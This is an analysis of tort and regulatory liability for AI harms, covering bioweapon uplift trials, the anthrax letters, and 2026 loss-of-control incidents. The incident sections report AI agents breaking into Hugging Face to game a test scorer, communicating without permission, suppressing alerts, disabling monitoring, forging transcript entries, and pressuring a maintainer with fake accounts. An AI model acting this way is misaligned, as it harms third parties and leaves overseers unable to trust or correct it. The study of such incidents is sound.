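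The trial also tested old models. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' conversations and found that the models had often given wrong advice. Models from 2026 no longer make several of the most damaging mistakes, so repeating the trial with them might show more uplift.

The effect was large on computer-based tasks, even with earlier models. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, and beat experts on three of the four sets of tasks that had expert scores. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more than novices, because they ask more precise questions and judge the answers better.

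The choice of comparison matters as much as the task. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial comparing a new model, Beam, with Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot. The result was not statistically significant, but the report concludes that neither model offers novices material uplift. The trial cannot support that conclusion, because it had no group limited to the internet and two equally dangerous models would also have shown no difference. The comparison does help answer the narrower question of whether releasing Beam makes things worse when Kimi K3 is already available.

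Developers also rely on expert judgment. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, Anthropic treats the model as able to give significant help to people with a basic technical background who want to make a known chemical or biological weapon, though it finds it hard to be fully confident about this. It judged that the model could not yet replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon. Biology experts who tested the model gave it a median score of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, meaning it saved them meaningful time. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations itself, and MCNAIR, an outside reviewer, urged it to run more tests with people and to commission independent risk assessments.

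### Tracing an attack to a person

In September and October 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax to American news organisations and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The first to die was Robert Stevens, a photo editor in Florida.

The FBI spent years investigating the wrong man for the 2001 anthrax letters. In 2002 the attorney general publicly called Steven Hatfill, a former researcher at an army laboratory, a "person of interest", and in 2008 the government agreed to pay him a settlement worth $5.8 million. By then investigators suspected Bruce Ivins, who worked on anthrax vaccines at the same laboratory. Ivins killed himself in July 2008 as prosecutors prepared to charge him, so no jury heard the evidence against him. The Justice Department closed the case in February 2010, more than eight years after the letters were mailed, and concluded that Ivins had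 acted alone.

Part of the case against Ivins was a scientific match between the anthrax in the letters and a flask he controlled. A National Academies committee reviewed that science at the FBI's request. It reported in 2011 that the evidence was consistent with the match but did not prove it, and that science alone could not establish where the anthrax had come from. The committee did not assess the other evidence, such as Ivins's unexplained late nights in the laboratory, so its report does not clear him.

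Few people harmed by AI could expect an investigation this extensive. Investigators conducted more than 10,000 interviews, and they could concentrate on the limited number of laboratories that held the right strain. That kind of search would be harder if AI models let people without specialist training or jobs in such laboratories carry out an attack, because there would be many more suspects.

People may also fail to recognise an attack. In 1984, members of a religious commune in Oregon contaminated food in restaurants and made 751 people ill. Health officials blamed poor hygiene among food workers, and the truth came out only a year later, when the commune's leader publicly accused some of his own followers.

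Victims can't always wait to sue until they know who was responsible. Florida gives families two years to sue over a wrongful death, so Stevens's widow, Maureen, had to sue in 2003, five years before the public heard of Ivins. She sued the federal government and Battelle, a private research institute, alleging that one of them had let the anthrax get out.

### Tracing success to a model

Even if the police find the attacker and records of months of questions to a chatbot, the developer can argue that the attacker would have succeeded without the chatbot. If there is no better evidence, a court could calculate the probability of causation as (RR − 1) ÷ RR, where RR is the chance of success with the chatbot divided by the chance without it.

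Hong and colleagues' estimate of 1.42 gives a probability of 30 percent, so the victims would lose, but they would win at the top of the range, 2.62, which gives 62 percent. Zhang's figure of 4.16 gives 76 percent, though it measures accuracy on computer tasks and nobody knows how well that predicts an attacker's success. Each side could therefore find an expert witness with a respectable experiment, but neither experiment would have tested the model the attacker used.

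The baseline, meaning the attacker's chance of success without the model, can decide the case by itself, even if everyone agrees that the chance with the model was 6 percent.

| Chance of success without the model | Relative risk | Probability that the model made the difference | Result under the usual standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6 | 83% | Victims win |
| 2% | 3 | 67% | Victims win |
| 3% | 2 | 50% | Victims narrowly lose |
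| 4% | 1.5 | 33% | Victims lose |

No existing trial can measure a baseline precisely enough to distinguish reliably between success rates of 2 percent and 4 percent. Researchers would need about 1,100 people in each group, compared with about 76 in the trial by Hong and colleagues. They would also need to study people like the attacker, whose skill, money and persistence might be unusual.

Estimates for single tasks can mislead too, because an attack requires several steps. If a model makes each of five independent steps 1.1 times as likely to succeed, the whole sequence becomes 1.6 times as likely to succeed, and the victims lose their case. They win if the figure for each step is 1.2, because the whole sequence is then 2.5 times as likely to succeed.

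The formula also makes it harder to hold developers liable for helping skilled attackers. Suppose a model raises a novice's chance of success from 2 to 6 percent and a trained biologist's from 30 to 36 percent. The model adds more danger by helping the biologist, six percentage points instead of four, but the probability that it caused the biologist's success is only 17 percent. Under the usual standard of proof, the developer would pay for the novice's attack but not for the biologist's, so liability would give it little reason to worry about the users most likely to succeed.

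However, uplift trials measure only how much a model helps people who are already trying. A model might also persuade someone that an attack was feasible when they would otherwise have given up on the idea. If a model doubles the number of attempts and makes each one 1.5 times as likely to succeed, there are three times as many successful attacks. The probability of causation is then 67 percent, compared with 33 percent from the higher success rate alone.

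Evidence about the particular attacker would be better than any of these averages. If the logs showed that someone had failed for months, asked the model what was wrong and then succeeded, a jury could reasonably conclude that the attacker would have kept failing without the model.

If a developer's model helped with an attack but a rival's model would have given the same answer, the developer can argue that removing its own model would have changed nothing. The rival can argue the same about an attack that used its model. A strict but-for test would let both companies escape liability, but judges can reject the excuse that someone else would have supplied the help.

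### Liability for another person's crime

Courts once commonly treated a deliberate crime as breaking the chain of responsibility between a careless defendant and the victim. They now tend to do so only if the defendant could not have foreseen the crime. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that AI developers have made foreseeability easier to prove by warning about misuse themselves. For example, Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI said in June 2025 that it expected some successors to its o3 model to reach the company's high-risk category for biology. A developer that had published such a warning would struggle to argue that an attack was unforeseeable.

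Maureen Stevens's lawsuit is the closest precedent. The government and Battelle argued that they had no duty under Florida law to protect the public from lethal materials, according to the Southeast Missourian. The Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court handling the case, asked Florida's Supreme Court whether that was right.

In *United States of America, Et Al. v. Maureen Stevens, Etc* (2008), Justice Anstead held for a four-to-one majority that a laboratory handling dangerous materials owes the general public reasonable care to stop anyone from taking and spreading them. He reasoned that people who create a foreseeable risk must guard against it, even if the danger comes from someone else's crime, and that the duty grows with the risk. The court compared the case with one about a car rental company whose number plates let robbers identify tourists. The company had no control over the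 robbers or special relationship with them, but it had exposed its customers to them. Stevens's claim was stronger in one respect, because she alleged that samples had been going missing from the army laboratory since 1992.

Justice Wells, dissenting, thought the court should have applied the strict liability rules for ultrahazardous activities. He believed these rules would have helped the plaintiff less, because they protect only people whom the laboratory should recognise as likely to be harmed, not the public at large.

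The ruling established only that the laboratories owed a duty. Stevens still had to prove that one of them had been careless and that its anthrax had killed her husband. In 2011, ten years after he died, the government settled for $2.5 million without admitting fault, so no court decided either question.

The law has given the gun industry much more protection. In a Florida case about a student who shot a teacher, Judge Polen held that a gun distributor had no duty to the teacher's widow, even if it could have added safety features. The gun worked as it should, and the distributor had sold it legally to a licensed dealer. Congress went further with the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act of 2005, which bars most suits against gun manufacturers and sellers over crimes that other people commit with their products. The act has exceptions, including one for companies that knowingly break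 laws on selling or marketing guns. Families of children killed at Sandy Hook Elementary School relied on that exception, and insurers for the gun manufacturer Remington paid them $73 million in 2022. But in 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously held that the act barred Mexico's suit against American gun manufacturers over cartel violence.

Congress has given AI developers no such immunity, so the outcome may depend largely on which precedent a judge finds more convincing. If someone steals a model's weights from a developer with poor security, the case looks like Stevens. If a developer publishes the weights and a buyer or downloader misuses them, the developer can compare itself to a company that sold a gun legally. It could add that a model has far more peaceful uses than anthrax does.

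A developer might also claim that its model's answers are protected speech. In Rice v. Paladin Enterprises (1997), a federal appeals court allowed victims' families to sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers after a murderer followed its instructions. But the publisher had conceded, for the purposes of that ruling, that it intended to help criminals, and an AI developer that had tried to block dangerous requests would not concede that.

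### Hosted and open-weight models

When a developer hosts a model on its own servers, it can watch for misuse, block it and keep the evidence. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including biological misuse. The company says it shared intelligence with the authorities where appropriate. The physician Céline Gounder examines the five biological cases in *Anthropic report* (2026). The cases involved scientists whose work could have supported weapons development, some of whom had used dummy accounts or intermediaries to get around Anthropic's restrictions.

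Anthropic had the conversations but could not tell what the scientists intended. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar, told Gounder it was impossible to determine what connection, if any, the research had to a state weapons programme. The same work can lead to a vaccine, and scientists might hide their location simply to use a better tool. Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* quotes the company's view that sophisticated users exploit this ambiguity to keep "plausible deniability".

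In one case, after Claude refused to help, the group sent its request to another model with weaker safeguards. Anthropic did not name the model or say whether it answered. An attacker who divided a project among several models would leave each developer with only part of the record, and perhaps nothing that looked suspicious.

A negligence claim against the developer of a hosted model would probably depend on its safeguards. Very strict safeguards hinder honest users. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a change that made biology questions trigger a switch to a less capable model about 85 percent less often. That helps students and people trying to understand their test results. After an attack, though, the victims' lawyers would ask whether the old setting would have stopped it.

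With an open-weight model, any record of the attacker's questions is on the attacker's own computer. Identifying the attacker took the FBI about seven years in the anthrax case. The developer also cannot cut off a user, and users can retrain the model to remove its refusals. Many leading open-weight developers are Chinese companies, and an American judgment against one would be hard to collect if its assets were in China. Weil still thinks a developer could plausibly be liable, and gives the example of a terrorist group that builds a weapon with a modified version of Meta's Llama 4. Victims would have to argue that publishing the model was itself careless, since the developer could not have stopped the attack later.

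### Would the harm be concentrated and traceable?

Biological attacks fit part of Weil's description of AI harms as "more concentrated and traceable" than those of climate change. Each victim suffers a serious injury, and governments would try much harder to find the attacker than to find someone who stole a bank login. Tracing the attack might be easy if the attacker had used a single hosted model and its logs had been kept.

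But tracing an attack to its source and tracing it to an AI's help can fail separately. The investigation of the 2001 anthrax letters produced a suspect and a probable source, but left room for scientific doubt. An investigation of an AI-assisted attack would have to do at least as well, and also establish what the attacker could have done without the AI, which current experiments can't show. After a pandemic, investigators might not identify even a probable source, since governments still disagree about whether Covid-19 came from a laboratory.

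Deterrence is weaker still because attacks are rare. Suppose there is a 0.1 percent chance each year that a developer's model helps cause a $1 trillion catastrophe, and a 30 percent chance that victims could trace and prove it. The expected harm is $1 billion a year. If the developer is worth $100 billion, it can expect to pay only $30 million a year, or 3 cents for each dollar of harm. Its managers would also probably see many profitable years without an attack, which could lead them to underestimate the risk.

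Weil concedes that punitive damages after near misses would work badly if small harms are unlikely to come first. A near miss with a biological weapon may also leave no victim to sue, because an attacker who fails in the laboratory has usually injured no one. The five cases that Anthropic disclosed had no known victims. A regulator could act without a victim. Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, told Gounder that Anthropic's efforts were voluntary and that no federal policy requires developers to test their models for these risks.

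### Scores for biological attacks

| | Latency | Diffusion | Attributability | Compensable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local attack with a hosted model | Medium | Low | Medium | Partly |
| Local attack with an open-weight model | Medium | Low | Low | Partly |
| Pandemic | Medium | Low | Low | No |

Latency is medium because an attacker might need more than a year to carry out an attack after getting a model's help, but doctors would notice the illness quickly. Explaining the attack could take much longer, which lowers attributability. Diffusion is low even for a pandemic, since a death or serious illness is a large enough loss to justify a lawsuit. A rich developer could pay for the deaths in a local attack, but American law would probably not compensate everyone whose business had to close. Keeping suspicious biology conversations for several years, beyond the usual deletion date, would make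 it easier to identify a hosted model that had helped the attacker. The victims would still have to prove what the attacker could have done without it.

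## Loss of control over AI systems

Loss of control means that an AI system acts harmfully against the wishes of the people running it. In a biological attack, the attacker intends the harm, and a developer can argue that the attacker is to blame. If an agent (an AI system that carries out tasks with little human direction) breaks into a stranger's computers by itself, the developer has no human attacker to blame. Such cases are legally difficult because most rules about deliberate wrongdoing assume a human wrongdoer.

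Some harms from loss of control are limited accidents that investigators can reconstruct from logs. Others are misconduct that comes to light months later, or that the system or its developer conceals. The worst would be a catastrophe in which nobody could stop the system. The incidents of 2026 provide good evidence about accidents, some about late discovery, and only hints about catastrophe.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

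In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Hugging Face was not one of the test's targets. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research investigated at OpenAI's request, without payment. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports their findings that about 1,200 agents had communicated with one another without permission and about 700 joined the attack. Their most common reason for joining was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it.

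Hugging Face detected the intrusion on its own and announced it on July 16, three days after the attack ended. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company used AI to sort through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. It had told law enforcement, but it did not know whose model was responsible or whether the model was hosted or open-weight.

OpenAI took longer to realise what had happened. On July 17 it contacted Hugging Face as a customer concerned about its own data, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). After an internal alert on July 19, it found evidence the next day that its own agents had carried out the attack, and it said so publicly on July 21. Without that admission, Hugging Face would have had good documentation of its loss but nobody to sue, at least until the police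 traced the attack.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that in late May an OpenAI team saw agents using the internet without permission. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert, but staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop. In a negligence case, these missed warnings would probably be the best evidence of carelessness.

The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). A Hugging Face employee quoted in Forlini's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026) found that the agents had only simulated every destructive command they sent to the company's cloud systems. The damage could otherwise have been much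 worse, but Hugging Face still had to rebuild machines, replace credentials and bring in outside specialists.

Neither company has announced any payment. In the announcement by OpenAI (2026), Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said his company was grateful for the collaboration. OpenAI gave Hugging Face access to a programme for trusted security users. Delangue has since called for a law requiring companies to publish records of what their engineers asked for and what their agents did, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. Hugging Face may have good business reasons never to sue, in which case no private lawsuit will test how the law applies to the best-documented incident so far.

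### The Medicare portal and the British test

On June 18, three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, an OpenAI agent got into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the Australian government did not notice. Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, reports that the agent accessed public and non-public files.

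Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports that OpenAI found the breach in mid-August, while reviewing old test activity because of the Hugging Face attack. It told the government on September 10, in an email to a public inbox. OpenAI therefore took about eight weeks to detect the breach and nearly four more to tell the victim. The company says it wanted to finish its investigation first and should have shared preliminary findings sooner. The agency was also slow, and did not ask OpenAI for details until September 22.

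Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*, 2026), but he also called the direct effects minor (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026). A breach of a private file may cost its owner very little money, so even a successful claim could bring only small damages.

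In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute was testing Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 when the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute described the incident in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) and reported that no harm resulted. If there had been harm, the maintainer could have considered suing both the institute, which ran the test, and Anthropic, which trained the model.

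The institute later replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person. The model attacked just as often. A replay like this could help courts with but-for causation, because it shows what would have happened if the defendant had acted differently. A maintainer who blamed the institute for not giving that warning would probably lose, since the warning made no difference. Nobody can rerun a human employee's decision. But a replay requires the original model, and OpenAI has deactivated and encrypted the research model that led the attack on Hugging Face, so a court would have to order the company to restore it.

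| Incident | Who reported it | How long it took | Who was responsible for the system | Loss shown | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | The victim, then OpenAI | 3 days after the attack ended, and 5 more to name OpenAI | OpenAI | Data and code accessed, repair costs | None announced |
| Medicare portal | OpenAI | 84 days | OpenAI | Non-public files accessed | None announced |
| British test | The institute | About three months to publish | The institute and Anthropic | None, according to the institute | None announced |

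### Incidents that nobody outside hears about

OpenAI has told California's attorney general that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents, according to the state. If those figures count the same kind of event, the public disclosures covered at most about a third of them. Many of the undisclosed incidents may have harmed nobody, but a victim with weaker security than Hugging Face may never find out it was harmed if no public report mentions it.

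Agents can also make incidents harder to discover. OpenAI reported in October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). In the July attack, more than 7 percent of the transcripts that METR and Redwood examined contained false entries that agents had made on purpose. The false entries they saw were all easy-to-notice trials, and they found no case in which an agent had changed the original transcripts. Greenblatt adds that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people and instead wanted to fool the scorer. For a court, the agents' motive matters less than whether the record can still be trusted.

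Other companies besides OpenAI have had such incidents. On November 12, four non-profit groups sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists an attempt to hack a university's digital library, a false report to the Philadelphia police, and an agent that got around a paywall to reach Georgia's vote counts. The groups may struggle to get their case heard, because private plaintiffs under that California law must have lost money or property themselves. This requirement does not apply to the state's attorney general.

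### California v. OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on November 16, 2026. Fifteen states had already demanded an explanation from the company, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, and Alabama had subpoenaed it in August. California had also served a subpoena, announced in the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

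California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction. It argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI chose to test models it knew were dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It makes two claims:

- **Unfair competition.** California bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state says OpenAI assured the public that it ran its tests under strict control, while failing to follow its own policies.
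- **Public nuisance.** This covers interference with a right that a whole community shares. The state says OpenAI's testing endangers anyone who relies on a computer connected to the internet.

Both claims are about the company's own conduct, so the state does not have to show that an AI system broke the law. The state also does not need to prove how much Hugging Face lost.

Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices, return money it obtained improperly and give up profits from the alleged violations. The state also seeks $2,500 per violation of the unfair competition law from each defendant, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. The total depends on what the court counts as a violation.

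| What counts as one violation | Number | Total penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Each loss of control OpenAI admitted | 80 | $400,000 |
| Each agent that joined the July attack | 700 | $3.5 million |
| Each person misled about safety, if there were a million | 1,000,000 | $5 billion |

Deception cases can involve large numbers of violations. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson, based on the number of misleading communications about its pelvic mesh implants. But the state would have to prove that OpenAI's statements were misleading and show how many people they reached. Penalties would go to public funds, and returning improperly obtained money would do little for Hugging Face, which lost data and staff time.

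The nuisance claim is less certain. In People v. ConAgra (2017), a California appeals court held three companies responsible for lead paint in old houses because they had promoted it for indoor use. The companies later settled for $305 million. But in 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court refused to treat marketing opioids as a nuisance. OpenAI can also argue that it has already fixed the problem.

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the suit seems to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. He pointed to the reports OpenAI has published and the safeguards it has strengthened. Bonta repeated the accusations in a newsletter on November 22, according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). No ruling had been reported by early December, but it was too soon to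 expect one because California normally gives defendants 30 days to respond after they receive a complaint.

The most useful result of a lawsuit would probably be an order about how OpenAI isolates and monitors its tests. The judge would then do much of a safety regulator's job, but for only one company and only after dozens of failures. By late August, OpenAI had paused some work on its models and delayed a release without waiting for a lawsuit, which suggests that publicity can change a company's behaviour faster than a court can. But publicity and lawsuits both require someone to disclose the incident.

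### Why employers' liability does not fit

Suppose a human tester at OpenAI had broken into Hugging Face to get a better score on a work assignment. Hugging Face could sue OpenAI under vicarious liability, which makes employers pay for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work. Hugging Face would not have to show that OpenAI had hired or supervised the tester carelessly.

Vicarious liability requires a wrong by the employee. An AI system is not a legal person and cannot commit a tort, so its operator cannot be vicariously liable for what it does. Hugging Face would have to prove that OpenAI itself had been careless. A company that replaces employees with AI agents can therefore face less liability for the same conduct.

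Courts or legislatures could treat an agent's actions as if a human employee had taken them. That would be fairly simple for a break-in, which is wrong whoever does it, but harder for a mistake. To decide whether an agent was careless when it deleted a customer's files, a court could compare it with a careful person or with other agents. The two comparisons could give opposite results, because an agent may write code much better than most people and still make errors that no person would make.

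*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) explains that a California law, AB 316, stops companies that develop, modify or use an AI system from using the system's autonomy alone as a defence. The law does not give victims a claim, so Hugging Face would still need to prove negligence or find another basis for suing.

### Models that never leave the company

Product liability has a different gap, because it depends on a commercial sale, and the main model in the attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. METR and Redwood estimate that GPT-5.6 Sol, which is on sale, was responsible for only about 5 percent of the activity. Even that share would be hard to blame on a defective product, because the test used a version that OpenAI had made less likely to refuse hacking requests and had never sold.

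European law has a similar gap. As The Next Web points out, the AI Act's duty to report serious incidents applies to a general-purpose model once it is on the market, so it may not have covered the research prototype. California's reporting law covers ordinary losses of control only if they cause death or injury.

These limits matter because developers usually run their most capable models internally before anyone else can use them, and may remove safeguards to see what the models can do. Negligence law does not require a sale, but it usually does not compensate purely financial losses, and much of Hugging Face's loss may have been purely financial. California also has an old tort for interfering with someone's property, but its Supreme Court held in Intel v. Hamidi (2003) that unwanted use of a computer system qualifies only if it damages the system or impairs its functioning. Hugging Face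 had to rebuild machines, which would help it meet that test, but the Australian government might find the test harder to meet.

### Ramakrishnan's malfunction rule

Courts already have a malfunction rule for products. If a new car's brakes fail on an ordinary road, the driver may not need to identify the faulty part, because brakes don't normally fail unless something is wrong with them. Ramakrishnan proposes a similar rule for negligence. A victim could take the case to a jury, without other evidence of carelessness, if a model did either of two things:

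- behaved in a way closely analogous to an intentional tort or a crime;
- clearly failed to meet legitimate expectations of safe performance.

The break-in fits the first description. OpenAI could reply that its agents were supposed to hack and chose the wrong target, but a company that asks an employee to practise burglary on a model house has not authorised the burglary of a real one. The jury would then be allowed, but not required, to infer that OpenAI had been careless.

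Hugging Face may not need that help, because OpenAI has published an account of the missed warnings. The rule would help a victim more against a company that published nothing. Companies would gain less by keeping quiet, since a victim could reach a jury without their files. A careful company would still have reason to keep good records, which it could use to show the jury that it had taken precautions.

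Ramakrishnan would also let victims recover financial losses when a model acts as a serious human wrongdoer would, which could allow Hugging Face to recover its other costs. Neither change would have identified whose model had attacked Hugging Face. Nor would either reveal a breach like the one in Australia, which the victim learned about only because the developer checked and then wrote to tell them.

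### Strict liability for unpredictable behaviour

Weil's case for strict liability starts from the fact that developers do not know how to make very capable systems safe. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, the lawyer Donald Hawthorne raises the related question of whether negligence is an adequate framework for AI agents if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk to third parties.

The choice between negligence and strict liability affects how many dangerous tests companies run, just as it affects how many models they release. Suppose a test has a one in 1,000 chance of causing a $50 million break-in even with every reasonable precaution, so the expected harm is $50,000. If the test is worth $30,000 to the company, a negligence rule lets it go ahead and owe nothing, while strict liability gives it a reason to cancel. But if other companies would also learn something worth $100,000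 from the test, cancelling it would be a mistake, so strict liability works best when the company running the test gets most of the benefit.

Animals, like AI systems, can be unpredictable and cannot commit torts, and the law has long had rules for them. The keeper of a wild animal is generally strictly liable for the injuries it causes. The owner of a dog traditionally becomes strictly liable after learning that the dog is dangerous. Both rules make the person in charge liable, so a court need not ask whether the animal did anything wrong. OpenAI would have trouble avoiding liability for the July attack even under the rule for dogs, because its staff had seen agents misbehave in May and June.

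Courts could reach a similar result by classifying such tests as abnormally dangerous. The usual definition requires a highly significant risk of physical harm that remains despite reasonable care. Testing an agent that can attack a hospital might qualify, but the Hugging Face attack caused no injuries, and much of its cost was staff time. A court might also decide that OpenAI failed to take reasonable care, which makes the case a poor one for establishing the new category.

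If strict liability did apply, Hugging Face would have to prove only that the agents caused its loss, and OpenAI has admitted that they attacked it. But a developer would then have less reason to admit an attack, because the admission would establish most of the case against it. That might not matter if the developer expects others to find out anyway, but it could matter a great deal for a breach like the Medicare one, which only OpenAI had noticed.

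### Following the interaction log

Yao proposed in June 2026 that courts look at how the person and the agent worked together, using the log as the main evidence. If the person controlled each step, the AI was a tool and ordinary product rules would apply. If the two were planning together, courts could borrow from the law on contractors and professional advice. If the agent changed its own goals without checking, which Yao calls "autonomous drift", the court would look for the point at which the agent departed from what the person had authorised.

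In one of Yao's examples, Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to get him a speaking slot or some meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He told the organisers that he could not pay, and ended up paying nearly €4,000 to attend. He had authorised the agent to seek access, but the log could help show whether he had authorised it to spend that much. Many disputes like this will probably involve a user, a developer and a third party who all blame one another. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Behind the Curtain*, expect substantial penalties for companies that use agents as well as for those that make them.

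The approach helps Hugging Face much less. OpenAI was both developer and user, so there was no dispute about dividing responsibility between the two roles. The attack would count as drift, since OpenAI had authorised a test and not a break-in. For drift, Yao draws on strict product liability and the rule about an employee's "frolic", under which an employer isn't liable for harm an employee causes while pursuing purely personal ends. Applied literally, the frolic rule would excuse OpenAI, and product liability would not apply to a model it never sold.

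The approach also depends heavily on the log. Yao would make forensic logging part of a developer's duty of care, and the false entries in the July transcripts are a good reason to do so. The log needs to be stored where the agent cannot change it, and victims need a way to get it. In this case, access depended on OpenAI's decision to share about 1,300 transcripts with outside investigators.

### The senators' proposal

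Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that in autumn 2026 several senators from both parties pushed for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced AI models. They argued that liability would give companies more reason to prevent cyberattacks by rogue agents. Congress has not passed any of the pending bills on advanced AI.

Existing criminal law is poorly suited to unintended attacks by AI agents. The main US federal hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, generally punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation. OpenAI says it did not intend the attack, and nobody has shown otherwise. Victims can also sue under the act, but it excludes claims for the negligent design of software. A new offence could cover recklessness, such as continuing a test after clear signs that agents had escaped.

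A rich company cannot treat the threat of prison as a business expense. But the threat might discourage the cooperation that made it possible to understand the July attack. An engineer who faces prosecution can refuse to answer questions, and a company's lawyers may advise against giving transcripts to outsiders. If Congress creates such an offence, it could reduce this problem by making prompt disclosure a reason for leniency and concealment a separate crime.

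### If nobody can stop the system

In a catastrophe, people might notice the harm at once and still be unable to prove its cause. Axios reported that during the July incidents, OpenAI's agents gained administrator-level access to part of the company's cloud infrastructure. A system with similar access and a stronger tendency to hide from people might be able to destroy the evidence against its developer.

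Damages, injunctions and prosecutions all work by changing what people do, but an operator that has lost control of an AI system cannot obey a court order to stop it. The threat of liability therefore has to work before control is lost, and it is weakest for a developer that could never pay for the damage.

Smaller incidents might give courts a chance to act in time. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the attack's investigators calls it a "major warning shot" that might be the last. This is a personal opinion, and the many incidents reported since July are some reason to expect more warnings. But lawsuits are slow, and California's complaint quotes current and former OpenAI employees who see a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". If they are right, the harm could come before a final judgment in the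 state's case.

### Scoring loss of control

| | Latency | Diffusion | Attributability | Compensable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logged, limited accident | Low | Low | High | Partly |
| Misconduct found late or hidden | Medium | Low | Low | Partly |
| Catastrophe | Medium | Low | Low | No |

Attributability is high for a logged accident once the developer has identified its system, as OpenAI did in July. Compensation is only partial because the law may not cover all of the victim's financial losses. The Medicare breach was discovered in less than a year, which would be low latency, but hidden misconduct is rated higher because other cases may take longer to discover or never come to light. Latency is medium for a catastrophe because a flaw might exist for more than a year before it causes obvious harm. Diffusion is low because each victim's loss would be large.

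The handling of hidden misconduct could improve the most. If developers had to keep logs that their agents could not alter, search those logs regularly, and promptly notify anyone whose systems an agent had entered, many of these cases would become logged accidents. These requirements would have to cover models in internal use, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing.

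## Damage larger than any defendant can pay

A company can lose only what it owns. If a developer worth $5 billion releases a model that does $200 billion of damage, $195 billion of the loss stays with the victims, and the developer has no financial reason to care about that part. This is the judgment-proof problem, and it arises even if victims notice the harm at once, trace it to the developer and prove their whole case.

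Ramakrishnan uses those figures in an example about a developer choosing among three safety regimes. The table adds the option of doing nothing. It assumes that liability is strict and that the developer is certain to pay as much as it can.

| Safety regime | Cost | Risk of catastrophe | Expected harm | Damages the developer expects to pay | Developer's total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million | $100 million |
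| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $50 million | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $25 million | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $5 million | $205 million |

Moving from the basic regime to the advanced one costs $40 million and prevents $1 billion in expected harm. But it reduces the developer's expected damages by only $25 million, so the developer stops at the basic regime. Society would gain most from the comprehensive regime, which costs another $150 million and prevents another $800 million in expected harm, but reduces the developer's expected damages by only another $20 million.

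The advanced regime pays for itself if a developer has more than $8 billion to lose, and the comprehensive regime pays for itself if the developer has more than $37.5 billion to lose. A developer therefore does not need $200 billion to make the right choice here.

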